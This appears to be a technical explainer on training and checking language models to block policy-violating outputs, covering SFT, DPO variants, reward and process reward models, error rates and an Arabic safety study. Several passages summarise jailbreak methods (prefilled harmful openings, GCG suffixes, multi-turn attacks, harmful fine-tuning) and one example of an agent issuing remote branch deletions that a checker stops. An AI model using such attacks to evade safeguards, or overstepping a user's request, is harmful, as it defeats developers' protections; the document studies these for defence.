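# Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and process reward models for blocking policy-violating outputs

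## What output blocking is and how it is measured

Output blocking means withholding output that a language model has produced, or is about to produce, because it breaks a written policy. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a model trained on enough text can continue a request for malware as fluently as a harmless one. Companies that offer these models therefore write usage policies and enforce them with methods that include training the model further and using a second model to check its output before it takes effect.

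The generator is the model that writes the answer or proposes an action, such as running a command. A policy-violating output is an answer, a reasoning step or a tool call (the generator's instruction to run an outside program) that the policy prohibits the system from producing or carrying out. Policies cover more than dangerous outputs. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developer documentation for its Claude models, lists cyber harm and biological harm among its categories, but also help with building competing AI models and prompts that ask the model to write out its internal reasoning, even though such prompts need not endanger anyone.

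### Four forms of a block

The most familiar form of output blocking is a refusal, in which the system declines to answer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. When asked for reasons why pregnant women should have their partners make decisions for them, the model replied that it could not provide a response promoting that idea. The generator wrote that refusal, but a separate classifier can also decline a request before the generator writes anything, in which case the system returns an empty answer.

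When a system replaces an answer, the user gets a different reply from the one the generator would have given. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how this works for Claude Fable 5. If someone asks a virology question and a classifier fires, the system sends the question to Claude Opus 5, which has less biological capability, and the user sees that model's answer.

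Stopped generation cuts an answer off midway. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* shows a reply containing only "Hello" and two dots, followed by a code that indicates to the developer's program that a classifier has intervened. According to the documentation, developers should discard the fragment. But when text appears on screen as the model writes it, the user has already seen whatever came before the cut, so this form of blocking is more useful the earlier the classifier acts.

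Blocking a tool call prevents it from running. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a programming agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete a batch of them. In auto mode, a second Claude model follows written instructions to check such commands before they run. It would stop this one because the user may have meant only local copies. The same deletion would be fine if the user had specifically asked for it, so the checker has to read the user's messages as well as the command. The agent receives the reason for the denial and can try something safer. After three denials in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops and turns to a human. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that auto mode had become standard on the company's Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

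### Three methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the generator to imitate example responses. A developer who wants refusals writes or collects them and pairs them with harmful requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the training as a per-token update in which the model learns to predict the next token of a particular text. The model is never shown a bad answer marked as bad. The wording of the examples also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the sentence that declines from the rationale that explains why, and reports fewer mistaken refusals after training on the rationale alone.

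Preference tuning uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better. The better response might be a refusal when the request is harmful and a compliant answer when it is harmless, so that the generator also learns when not to refuse. Training pushes the generator towards the whole chosen response and away from the whole rejected one. Developers collect comparisons because people find it hard to put a number on an answer but easy to say which of two is better (Wang, 2025, *Lecture 4 Post-Training and Safety Alignment*). Developers can train the generator on the pairs directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). Or they can first train a reward model to score answers in line with the labelers' rankings, then use reinforcement learning, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), to steer the generator towards high scores.

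A process reward model (PRM) scores the steps on the way to an answer. The idea comes from mathematical reasoning, where annotators mark each line of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect. For blocking, a step can be a line of reasoning, part of an unfinished answer or a tool call, and each step is labelled as safe or unsafe. Lambert notes that the original labels apply to the step itself and do not necessarily show whether the model is on the right path. Blocking has the same limitation, because steps that each look harmless can add up to an answer that breaks the policy. A guard model is similar to a PRM. It is a classifier that runs beside the generator and labels inputs, outputs or actions as safe or unsafe. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a guard model on step labels so that it can classify a single tool call before the agent carries it out.

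### What the label is, and when it is used

Developers make two separate choices when using these methods, and comparing the methods as three rival products conflates them. The first is which kind of label to collect: a demonstration, a comparison or a step label. The second is whether to use the label to train the generator or to check its outputs while people are using the system.

A developer can use a reward model fitted to preference pairs to block violating outputs in two ways. One is to train the generator with it, so that the generator itself learns to refuse, and not use the reward model after training. The other is to keep the reward model running as a critic, a separate model that scores complete outputs so that the system can rank or reject them. With a critic, the generator may still write violating answers, which the system rejects based on their scores.

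| Label | To train the generator | To check outputs at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | SFT: the generator imitates refusals and helpful answers | No direct use: an example to copy is not a score |
| Preference pair | DPO on the pairs, or a reward model that supplies the reward for PPO | The reward model acts as a critic and ranks or rejects finished answers |
| Step label | Step scores act as rewards, or sort reasoning paths into better and worse training examples | A PRM or guard scores each step, and the system drops a branch, ends the answer or holds a tool call |

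Guard models can also learn by imitation, which qualifies the empty-looking cell in the first row. Zheng and colleagues begin by training theirs on about 3,000 example verdicts, which teach it how to judge an action rather than how to answer a user.

In best-of-N, a common way to use a critic at run time, the generator writes N answers and the system returns the one the critic scores highest. Wang presents this as a way to align a model without changing its weights. Alone, it is a weak block, because if all N answers break the policy, the user still receives the highest-scoring one. To block such answers, a developer has to add a minimum score and a fallback response for when no answer reaches it.

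One team might preference-tune a generator while another uses a process reward model to check the outputs of an unmodified one. If their results differ, the cause can't be determined from that comparison alone, because the difference could come from the labels or from applying one method during training and the other at inference.

### Two error rates

Two error rates measure how well a blocking system works. The miss rate is the share of harmful test cases in which a violating output gets through, and the benign refusal rate is the share of permitted requests that the system refuses. A miss rate means little on its own, because a system that refuses everything has a miss rate of zero.

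Researchers use different names for the miss rate and the benign refusal rate. Zheng and colleagues call the miss rate the attack success rate, Al Hasan and Biswas call it the harmful compliance rate, and *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) calls it the false acceptance rate (FAR). Al Hasan and Biswas call the benign refusal rate the over-refusal rate, and *TRIDENT* (2025) calls it the false rejection rate. Anthropic uses the general statistical terms, false-negative rate for misses and false-positive rate for mistaken blocks. *Refuse without Refusal* reports one metric, CR, for both kinds of prompt. CR should be low on harmful prompts, where it corresponds to the miss rate, and high on harmless prompts, where the benign refusal rate is 1 − CR.

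Papers use different names for their measures and also count refusals differently. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each response with a list of stock refusals and counts a match as a refusal, whatever follows. An answer that begins with an apology and then helps in full would count against the model. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) uses a language model to classify each response as direct refusal, full compliance or safe partial compliance. On harmless prompts, both kinds of compliance count as success, so the apologetic answer would probably pass.

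The choice of harmless prompts matters at least as much. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an ordinary programming question that shares vocabulary with a violent one. A test full of such prompts will show far more mistaken refusals than one like *TRIDENT*, which draws its safe prompts from existing question sets in law, finance and medicine and finds rates below 1.2% for every model. A low rate on easy prompts is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles harmless prompts that sound harmful.

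An operating point is the pair of rates that one configuration achieves on harmful and benign requests. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, use the term for a model's refusal rates on the two kinds of prompt. Under their rule for comparing two points, one is better outright only if it is at least as good on both rates and strictly better on one. Otherwise, the choice depends on which error is worse.

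Do the rates trade off? Within a single system they usually do. Auto mode has a fast first check that leans towards blocking, and a slower second check that reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. In Anthropic's tests the second check cut mistaken blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of real tool calls, while the share of real overreaching actions that slipped through rose from 6.6% to 17%. (That second set held only 52 actions, so 17% is about nine of them. Real violations are scarce, which makes miss rates hard to pin down.)

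Al Hasan and Biswas measured 21 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across them (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Airavata, a model built for Indian users, refused 40.7% of benign prompts and still complied harmfully with 11.7% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't show that a model is safe, and some models are better than others at telling harmful requests from benign ones. Changing a system's threshold reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, but better training can reduce one without increasing the other.

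Developers decide how strictly to block by weighing the harm from missed violations against the harm from mistaken blocks. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting many mistaken blocks, because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules defining which biology content is in scope, retrained the classifier, and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in testing.

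### A non-refusal is not always a violation

Many studies count refusals, because refusals are easy to recognise, and readers tend to treat every other response as harmful. Zbib and colleagues had human annotators review a sample of responses, and they found 44 replies to harmful prompts that did not effectively refuse. Of these, 25 were harmful, nine mixed a refusal with leaked content, six were confused or irrelevant, and four steered the user somewhere safe. Treating all 44 as misses would overstate the number of misses by ten, or by 19 if the mixed replies do not count as violations. The sample was small and stratified, so the proportions will not transfer to other models, but one minus the refusal rate on harmful prompts will still tend to exaggerate their miss rates.

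An alternative is to count harmful responses directly, but harmful compliance is harder to measure than over-refusal, even though it matters more. When Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge the same responses, the over-refusal figures were nearly the same for both judges, but the harmful compliance figures differed substantially.

### Why small error rates can still mean mostly mistaken blocks

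Benchmarks often contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Real traffic may have a very different mix, which changes what an operating point means in practice. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and it blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of benign ones. It would block 950 harmful requests and 9,990 benign ones.

There are 1,000 harmful requests, so the service blocks 950 and misses 50. There are 999,000 benign requests, and 1% of those is 9,990. The service has made 10,940 blocks, and fewer than 9% of them are correct. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful requests blocked and *b* the benign refusal rate, then

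share of blocks that are correct = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, about 99% of the same system's blocks would be correct. Raising *c*, the share of harmful requests caught, from 95% to 99% leaves the share of correct blocks at about 9%. Lowering *b* helps, but *b* has to fall below 0.1% before correct blocks outnumber mistaken ones.

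The invented service may still be a good one, because 50 misses might matter more than 9,990 annoyed users if a single miss could be disastrous. The harm from a mistaken block also depends on its form, since a replaced answer may still be useful but a refusal leaves the user with nothing. For an agent, mistaken blocks can accumulate within one task. At a rate of 0.4% per tool call, a job of 100 calls has about a one-in-three chance of at least one mistaken block, if the errors are independent. Anthropic makes this tolerable by letting the agent continue and look for another route, so a mistaken block usually causes one retry instead of ending the job.

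## How demonstrations, preference pairs and step labels teach a model to block

Each of the three methods adjusts a model's parameters to lower a number called the loss. How a method calculates the loss determines what it teaches the model, and a small example can show the differences.

A user asks for a text message that will trick someone into revealing a bank password. One possible answer is a refusal, 20 tokens long, that begins "I can't help". Another is a violating answer, 30 tokens long, that begins "Sure, here's a message" and supplies one. Suppose the generator gives the refusal a log-probability of −20 and the violating answer a log-probability of −15. (These numbers are invented, as are all the others in this example.)

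A log-probability is the natural logarithm of the chance that the model writes exactly that text. Any particular text of 20 tokens is very unlikely, so the figures are well below zero. The gap of 5 means the generator is about 150 (*e*⁵) times more likely to write this violating answer than this refusal.

### Imitating the refusal

In SFT, the loss is the cross-entropy of the example response:

SFT loss = −[log π(*y*₁ | *x*) + log π(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log π(*yₙ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₙ*₋₁)]

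*x* is the prompt, *y*₁ to *yₙ* are the tokens of the refusal, and π is the probability the generator assigns to each token given the ones before it. The sum in brackets is the refusal's log-probability, which starts at −20, so the loss starts at 20. If training raises the log-probability to −8, the loss falls to 8.

The violating answer does not appear in this formula. If its log-probability stays at −15, the refusal is now about 1,100 times more likely, but it could also rise to −12 and the loss would still be 8. Because probabilities sum to one, making the refusal more likely takes some probability from the violating answer. This happens at the first position, where raising the probability of "I" lowers that of "Sure". But SFT gives no direct signal about what should follow an opening "Sure", because no training example continues from there.

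### Refusals a few tokens deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) showed how much can depend on an answer's opening tokens. Given 330 harmful instructions, base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no safety training, answered harmfully 68.6% and 85.4% of the time. Forcing each answer to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut those rates to 2.1% and 1.0%. A refusal is the natural way to finish a sentence that starts like that, so a model can look safe on a benchmark after learning little more than to begin its answers this way.

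They also found evidence that safety training had taken this shortcut. They compared the next-token probabilities of each base model with those of its safety-trained version at each token in a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

This kind of refusal is easy to get around. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first few tokens of the answer and lets the model continue. The safety-trained models' miss rate rose from near zero to over 50% as the prefilled harmful text grew longer. Further training can also undo the refusal. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its miss rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. Those updates changed the probabilities of the answer's first tokens most.

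SFT produces shallow refusals because people do not naturally write training examples that start to comply and then refuse. Reinforcement learning also produces them, because the model earns rewards on answers it has written itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it receives almost no penalty for what it would have written next.

To fix this, Qi and colleagues proposed supplying the missing examples. A recovery example contains the start of a harmful answer followed by a refusal. In the password case, it might read "Sure, here's a message: Your account has" and then "I can't help with this". Training on such examples changed the model's behaviour deeper into the answer and often made the model more robust to attacks.

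Those experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and later work has qualified their results. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open the assistant's turn at points partway through an answer, then read the model's internal state at those markers. That state clearly distinguished harmful from harmless answers, increasingly so as the answer went on, while the state at ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal. This suggests that a model can continue a harmful answer while still representing it as harmful. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged form of DPO suppressed unsafe answers about three times as much in total as standard DPO. The effect extended past the opening, with mean suppression between tokens 20 and 100 rising from 3.3 to 9.0.

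### Preferring the refusal

Preference tuning includes the violating answer in the loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to do this without reinforcement learning. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of comparisons. In this model, every answer has a score, and a labeler prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(score of A − score of B). The sigmoid function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For example, the probability is 0.5 if the scores are equal and about 0.91 if A's score is 2.3 higher.

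In PPO, a separate reward model provides the scores. DPO obtains them from the generator, by a derivation that Lambert works through in full. Reinforcement learning looks for a generator that earns high rewards without moving too far from the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before preference tuning. For any reward *r*, the best such generator is

π\*(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

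where π₀ is the reference model, β sets how heavily to penalise drift away from it, and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities for a prompt sum to one. Solving for *r* gives β · log(π\*/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. An answer's score is therefore β times the change in its log-probability since preference tuning began. Writing *d*⁺ for that change in the better answer and *d*⁻ for the change in the worse one,

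DPO loss = −log σ(β(*d*⁺ − *d*⁻)).

With β = 0.1, the loss before training is −log 0.5, or 0.69, because both changes are zero. Suppose training moves the log-probability of the refusal from −20 to −22 and that of the violating answer from −15 to −40. Then *d*⁺ is −2, *d*⁻ is −25, and the difference is 23. The loss falls to −log σ(2.3), or about 0.10, even though the generator is now about seven times less likely to write the refusal than it was before training.

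The lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair, which do not appear in the loss. This is harmless if those answers are other refusals, but one of them could be a scam message with different wording.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and show that it can be severe. In one of the simplest tests, they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer the answer "No" to the answer "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose. In a more realistic test, they used direct preference training to try to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

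It may seem odd that the better answer loses probability when the loss would fall further if it gained. The reason is that both answers depend on the same parameters, so pushing one down can drag the other down with it. Razin and colleagues predict when this will happen from the model's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors it computes as it reads a text. If *H*⁺ is the sum of those vectors over the better answer and *H*⁻ the sum over the worse one, their score for a pair is

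*H*⁺ · *H*⁻ − |*H*⁺|².

The score is high when the model represents the two answers similarly. Two refusals that differ only in tone would probably score higher than a refusal paired with a full set of instructions. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the collapse in refusals and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible conclusion by tracking the stances that models took on topics such as immigration and abortion, so their results concern opinions, not refusals. SFT set those stances early, and later preference tuning on standard datasets hardly changed them because the chosen and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. Preference tuning did shift the stances when the researchers built pairs with clearly contrasting values. Together, the two papers suggest that near-identical pairs are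 at best a weak way to teach refusal and at worst a harmful one.

### Separating the two pushes

In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trace DPO's weakness on refusals to two problems with its gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the model.

DPO's push on the refusal weakens too soon. Each step pushes the refusal up and the violating answer down, and multiplies both pushes by σ(β(*d*⁻ − *d*⁺)). This weight depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it shrinks as the gap widens, even if the refusal has become less likely. In the password example, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.09 by the end of training, although the refusal is less likely than at the start.

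The other problem with DPO is that its loss doesn't directly lower the probability of answers outside the pair. When SFT raises the probability of one response, its gradient also contains a term that slightly lowers the probability of all responses, which helps keep unseen ones unlikely. In DPO, that term appears once for the refusal and once, with the opposite sign, for the violating answer, so it cancels.

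Zhao and colleagues' alternative, DOOR, handles the two answers separately. For the refusal it uses the SFT loss on recovery examples, with a harmful opening of random length placed before the refusal. For the violating answer it uses negative preference optimization (NPO), a loss that pushes an answer's probability below its level in the reference model:

NPO loss = −(2/β) log σ(−β*d*⁻)

In the password example, ignoring the harmful opening, the refusal's part of the loss would rise from 20 to 22. The total would still fall, because the drop in the violating answer counts for more. But the push on the refusal would stay at full strength throughout training, whatever happened to the violating answer.

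A second version, W-DOOR, also gives more weight to tokens that help turn a harmful answer into a refusal, such as "cannot" after a harmful opening. It identifies them as the tokens that a safety-tuned model, such as one trained with DPO, makes much more likely than the reference model does. Both versions include ordinary helpful examples in training to preserve the model's general abilities.

The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. The first three columns of figures are miss rates under attack. In the GCG suffix attack, a program searches for a string that stops the model from refusing when added to the prompt. HellaSwag tests general ability.

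| Training | Prefilled opening | GCG suffix | Multi-turn conversation | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 57.7% |
| SFT with recovery examples | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 56.4% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 56.4% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 56.5% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 57.3% |

DOOR and plain SFT with recovery examples both clearly beat DPO on prefilled openings, and the SFT accounts for most of the improvement over the original model. Separately training the model away from violating answers seems to matter more for the suffix attack. None of the methods does much against an attacker who works towards the harmful request over several turns. Zhao and colleagues suggest this may be because the refusal training data contained no long conversations.

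The DPO model also gave the tokens of the safe answer a lower probability after a harmful opening than the original model did, which is the pattern in the password example.

The benign refusal rates are harder to interpret. On XSTest, a set of prompts built to catch mistaken refusals, Zhao and colleagues report refusal rates of 40.9% for the original Llama model, 45.6% after DPO and 44.0% after W-DOOR. These rates would be very high for harmless prompts, but 200 of XSTest's 450 prompts are unsafe, and a model that refused all of those and no others would have a refusal rate of 44.4%. If the reported rates cover both kinds of prompt, they are a poor measure of mistaken refusals.

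Lambert notes that the practical effect of falling probabilities in DPO is not well understood, and that the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice among DPO's many variants. The success of recovery examples fits that view. A developer can easily check whether the refusal's probability is falling by tracking its log-probability during training, as well as the gap between it and the rejected response's.

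### Other ways to change the preference loss

*ORPO* (2024) combines SFT and preference tuning in a single stage and needs no reference model. Its loss, as *RainbowPO* (2024) sets it out, is

ORPO loss = −log *p*⁺ − λ log σ(log odds(*p*⁺) − log odds(*p*⁻)).

Here *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the geometric mean per-token probabilities of the better and worse answers, used so that length matters less. The odds of *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and λ weights the comparison. The first term is SFT on the refusal. *ORPO* uses odds because a plain ratio of probabilities would suppress the worse answer too harshly while the model is still learning the task through SFT.

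The SFT term penalizes a drop in the refusal's probability, but the preference term can outweigh that penalty when λ is large. With λ = 0.1, the change in the password example raises the ORPO loss from 1.13 to 1.15, so training would discourage it. With λ = 1, the same change lowers the loss from 2.29 to 1.64.

A different problem is that the answer people prefer may itself break the policy. Labelers who judge helpfulness could well choose the scam message over the refusal, and DPO would then teach the generator to write scams. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, deal with this by adding a safe-or-unsafe label to each answer and editing the pairs before training:

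- If the preferred answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the two change places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

They also add a safety margin *m* to pairs that contain one safe and one unsafe answer, which changes the loss to −log σ(β(*d*⁺ − *d*⁻) − *m*). In the password example, a margin of 2 raises the loss from 0.10 to 0.55, so training keeps widening the gap between the two answers. This does not guarantee that the refusal itself becomes more likely.

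In theory, the best possible generator under this objective never produces an unsafe answer. Real training only approaches that. On a standard safety dataset, a scoring model judged about 97% of SafeDPO's answers harmless, while GPT-4 judged all of them harmless. On the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, these were the results for SafeDPO and some of the alternatives:

| Method | Miss rate | Benign refusal rate |
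|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness preferences | 85.5% | 0% |
| The same, without pairs whose preferred answer is unsafe | 73.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness preferences | 18.5% | 4% |
| Safe RLHF (reward and cost models, with PPO) | 15.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 0% | 12.4% |

The benign refusal rates come from the benchmark's 250 safe prompts. Deleting the bad pairs helped only a little, so most of SafeDPO's gain must come from reversing pairs and adding a margin. Kim and colleagues found that the reversals matter more than the margin. SafeDPO was already very safe without a margin, and adding one to ordinary DPO did not make it as safe.

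SafeDPO caught 31 more unsafe requests than Safe RLHF but also refused 23 more safe ones, so neither method is better on both counts. Five human annotators rated answers to 100 questions and found almost no difference between the two in safety (0.94 and 0.93) or helpfulness (both about 0.50).

### Scoring finished answers

A critic learns from the same preference pairs, but the scores come from a separate model. Developers usually build one by taking a language model and adding a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a single number. The Bradley–Terry loss for a pair is

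critic loss = −log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻),

where *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the scores of the better and worse answers. If the critic gives the refusal 1.2 and the scam message −0.8, the difference is 2 and the loss is about 0.13.

Once trained, the critic can rank answers, as in best-of-N, or reject those below a minimum score. Ranking works as long as the order is right, and here the refusal scores highest. With a threshold of 0, the system would withhold the scam message even if it were the only candidate.

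The loss trains a critic to rank answers, but not to decide which ones to reject. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the difference at 2 and the loss at 0.13, yet both answers would pass the threshold. Each comparison uses answers to the same prompt, so the critic could add a different amount for every prompt without changing the loss. A score of 0.5 might mean "clearly safe" for one prompt and "the less harmful of two violations" for another.

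A critic can therefore rank answers almost perfectly and still be unreliable with a fixed threshold. Before using the critic to block answers, a developer has to test the threshold on answers that people have labelled safe or unsafe, across the kinds of prompt the system will receive. The developer can also train the scorer directly on those labels, one answer at a time, so that a high score indicates a safe answer and not just one that is better than the alternative.

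Pairs also leave out how much better one answer is than the other. A slightly rude refusal and a working scam message can both appear as the rejected answer, and the basic loss treats the two pairs alike. According to Lambert, Meta added a term for the strength of the preference when it trained Llama 2's reward model, then removed it for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk.

### Scoring each step

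A process reward model learns from step labels instead of pairs. Suppose the generator works towards the scam message in three steps: it notes that banks send alerts by text, recalls how genuine alerts are worded, and drafts a fake one that asks for the password. An annotator labels the first two steps safe (1) and the third unsafe (0). If *sᵢ* is the model's estimate of the probability that step *i* is safe, and *yᵢ* is the label, the loss is the cross-entropy summed over steps:

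PRM loss = −Σᵢ [*yᵢ* log *sᵢ* + (1 − *yᵢ*) log(1 − *sᵢ*)]

With scores of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.40, the three steps contribute 0.01, 0.03 and 0.51 to the loss. Nearly all of the loss comes from the third step, so training mostly corrects the score for that step. A single label for the whole answer would not identify which part was at fault. Step labels also give scores a fixed meaning, which a Bradley–Terry critic's scores lack, although a developer still has to check how accurate the scores are.

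A process reward model scores each step using the prompt and all earlier steps. It can therefore learn that a step is unsafe because of what came before it, if the annotators labelled steps with that context in mind.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes soft labels, which are numbers between 0 and 1 rather than yes or no, and a version of the loss that compares pairs of steps. One way to produce soft labels automatically, which reduces annotation costs, is to have the generator finish the answer many times from a given step. If four of ten continuations end safely, the label is 0.4. Unlike an annotator's label, this one estimates how often the step leads to a safe ending. Some process reward models also write a short critique of the step before scoring it.

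Besides dropping weak branches during a search, a system can use step scores to judge a finished answer. It then has to combine them into one number, and the choice of rule can decide the outcome. With a threshold of 0.5, the scam message fares as follows:

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.99 + 0.97 + 0.40) / 3 | 0.79 | Pass |
| Minimum | lowest of the three | 0.40 | Block |
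| Product | 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.40 | 0.38 | Block |

Averaging the step scores lets safe steps make up for an unsafe one, even though one violating step is enough to break a policy. Padding the output with safe steps makes this worse. For example, ten steps at 0.99 followed by one at 0.40 have a mean of 0.94. Averaging may still be reasonable for judging the general quality of reasoning.

The product of the step scores has the opposite weakness, since it falls as an answer gets longer even if nothing is wrong. If every step scores 0.97, the product drops below 0.5 at the 23rd step. A developer who uses the product therefore needs a threshold that allows for length to avoid blocking long, harmless answers.

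The minimum avoids both problems and suits blocking best of the three. It also works during generation, because the system can stop at the first step that scores below the threshold. However, one mistaken score is enough to block a harmless answer, and the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps, as it does with the number of an agent's tool calls. If 1% of safe steps wrongly score below the threshold, independently of each other, the system would block about 39% of harmless 50-step answers.

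## Refusal examples, preference pairs and a guard on five Arabic-capable models

Zbib and colleagues trained five models with SFT and then DPO. They also tried a guard model before and after SFT, so the three methods can be compared on a single test. They did not use a process reward model. Two of the five models, Fanar-1-9B and ALLaM-7B, come from Arabic-focused projects in Qatar and Saudi Arabia. The other three, Meta's Llama-3-8B and the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, are multilingual. The study covers 130 training runs.

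The test prompts come from *AraSafe*, for which Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly (2025) recruited 110 Arabic speakers to write questions for a chatbot, including some on dangerous topics. Two experts labelled each prompt and agreed 97% of the time on whether it was harmful. They labelled a question about opening a parked car without a key as harmful, but disagreed about one on treating a broken bone. Zbib and colleagues used 10,823 benign prompts and 1,254 harmful ones, mostly in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language.

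Before any further training, Qwen 7B refused 8.3% of benign prompts and 69.9% of harmful ones. The pairs of figures below give these two rates in the same order, as in 8.3/69.9.

Another language model, Qwen3Guard, classified each response as a refusal or not. When two annotators checked a sample of 300 responses, its labels matched their final labels 88.7% of the time. Its errors made the models look better than they were. On that sample, its labels gave 16.7/82.0, while the human labels gave 23.3/76.7. The sample was stratified, so these gaps can't be used to correct every result, but they are as large as some of the differences between methods. Automatic judges can also err in the other direction. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic models, reviewed outputs from a different Arabic safety test and found that many of the reported failures were false positives.

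### Training on refusals alone

As a diagnostic, Zbib and colleagues fine-tuned each model on harmful prompts paired with refusals and nothing else.

| Model | Step 0 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 19.3/86.0 | 30.0/92.3 | 99.9/100 | 100/100 | 99.9/100 |
| Fanar | 29.2/74.6 | 46.3/87.5 | 96.0/99.9 | 96.2/100 | 96.8/100 |
| Llama | 10.4/79.9 | 26.5/92.7 | 100/100 | 100/100 | 100/100 |
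| Qwen 3B | 9.5/71.0 | 9.5/72.3 | 15.7/85.2 | 23.4/90.1 | 82.8/100 |
| Qwen 7B | 8.2/70.0 | 9.4/74.2 | 18.4/92.0 | 38.6/98.0 | 85.4/99.8 |

Each step used 32 examples, so 320 refusals were enough to make three of the models refuse almost everything. The Qwen models took about 960. A model can lower the SFT loss on this data by refusing more often regardless of the prompt, and no example in the training set raises the loss for doing so.

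### Adding helpful examples

The obvious remedy is to mix in benign prompts with helpful answers. Zbib and colleagues machine-translated harmful prompts from BeaverTails, an English safety dataset, into Modern Standard Arabic and paired them with refusals. They took the benign examples from a separate Arabic instruction dataset. They tried mixtures containing 5% to 30% refusals, with the rest benign. For each model, they considered only the runs that refused at least 90% of harmful prompts, a target they describe as illustrative, and selected the one that refused the fewest benign prompts.

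The table shows the selected SFT runs alongside the results of the later stages.

| Model | Untuned | SFT on a mixture | SFT, then DPO | SFT + guard | Untuned + guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 19.4/86.2 | 16.5/92.3 | 16.3/88.1 | 16.9/89.2 | 19.4/86.7 |
| Fanar | 28.8/74.7 | 14.0/90.0 | not measured | 22.0/93.7 | 5.4/82.2 |
| Llama | 10.6/79.6 | 22.0/92.8 | 31.3/96.2 | 18.5/89.9 | 14.0/81.7 |
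| Qwen 3B | 9.5/71.1 | 22.6/92.8 | 17.9/86.1 | 14.8/82.4 | 10.1/72.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 8.3/69.9 | 18.6/92.4 | 13.7/89.5 | 11.6/86.9 | 8.8/71.5 |

SFT on a mixture avoided the collapse. ALLaM and Fanar, which had refused the most benign prompts before training, refused more harmful prompts and fewer benign ones afterward. The trade-off remained for the other three models, which refused far more harmful prompts than before but also more than doubled their benign refusal rates.

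For Qwen 7B, the helpful examples may not have contributed much. After ten steps, the refusal-only run refused 18.4% of benign prompts and 92.0% of harmful ones, almost the same as the selected mixture's 18.6% and 92.4%. Relying on early stopping would be risky, though, because five steps later the model refused 38.6% of benign prompts. For ALLaM, the mixture was clearly better. It refused 16.5% of benign prompts, compared with 30.0% for the refusal-only run at step 5, while both refused 92.3% of harmful ones.

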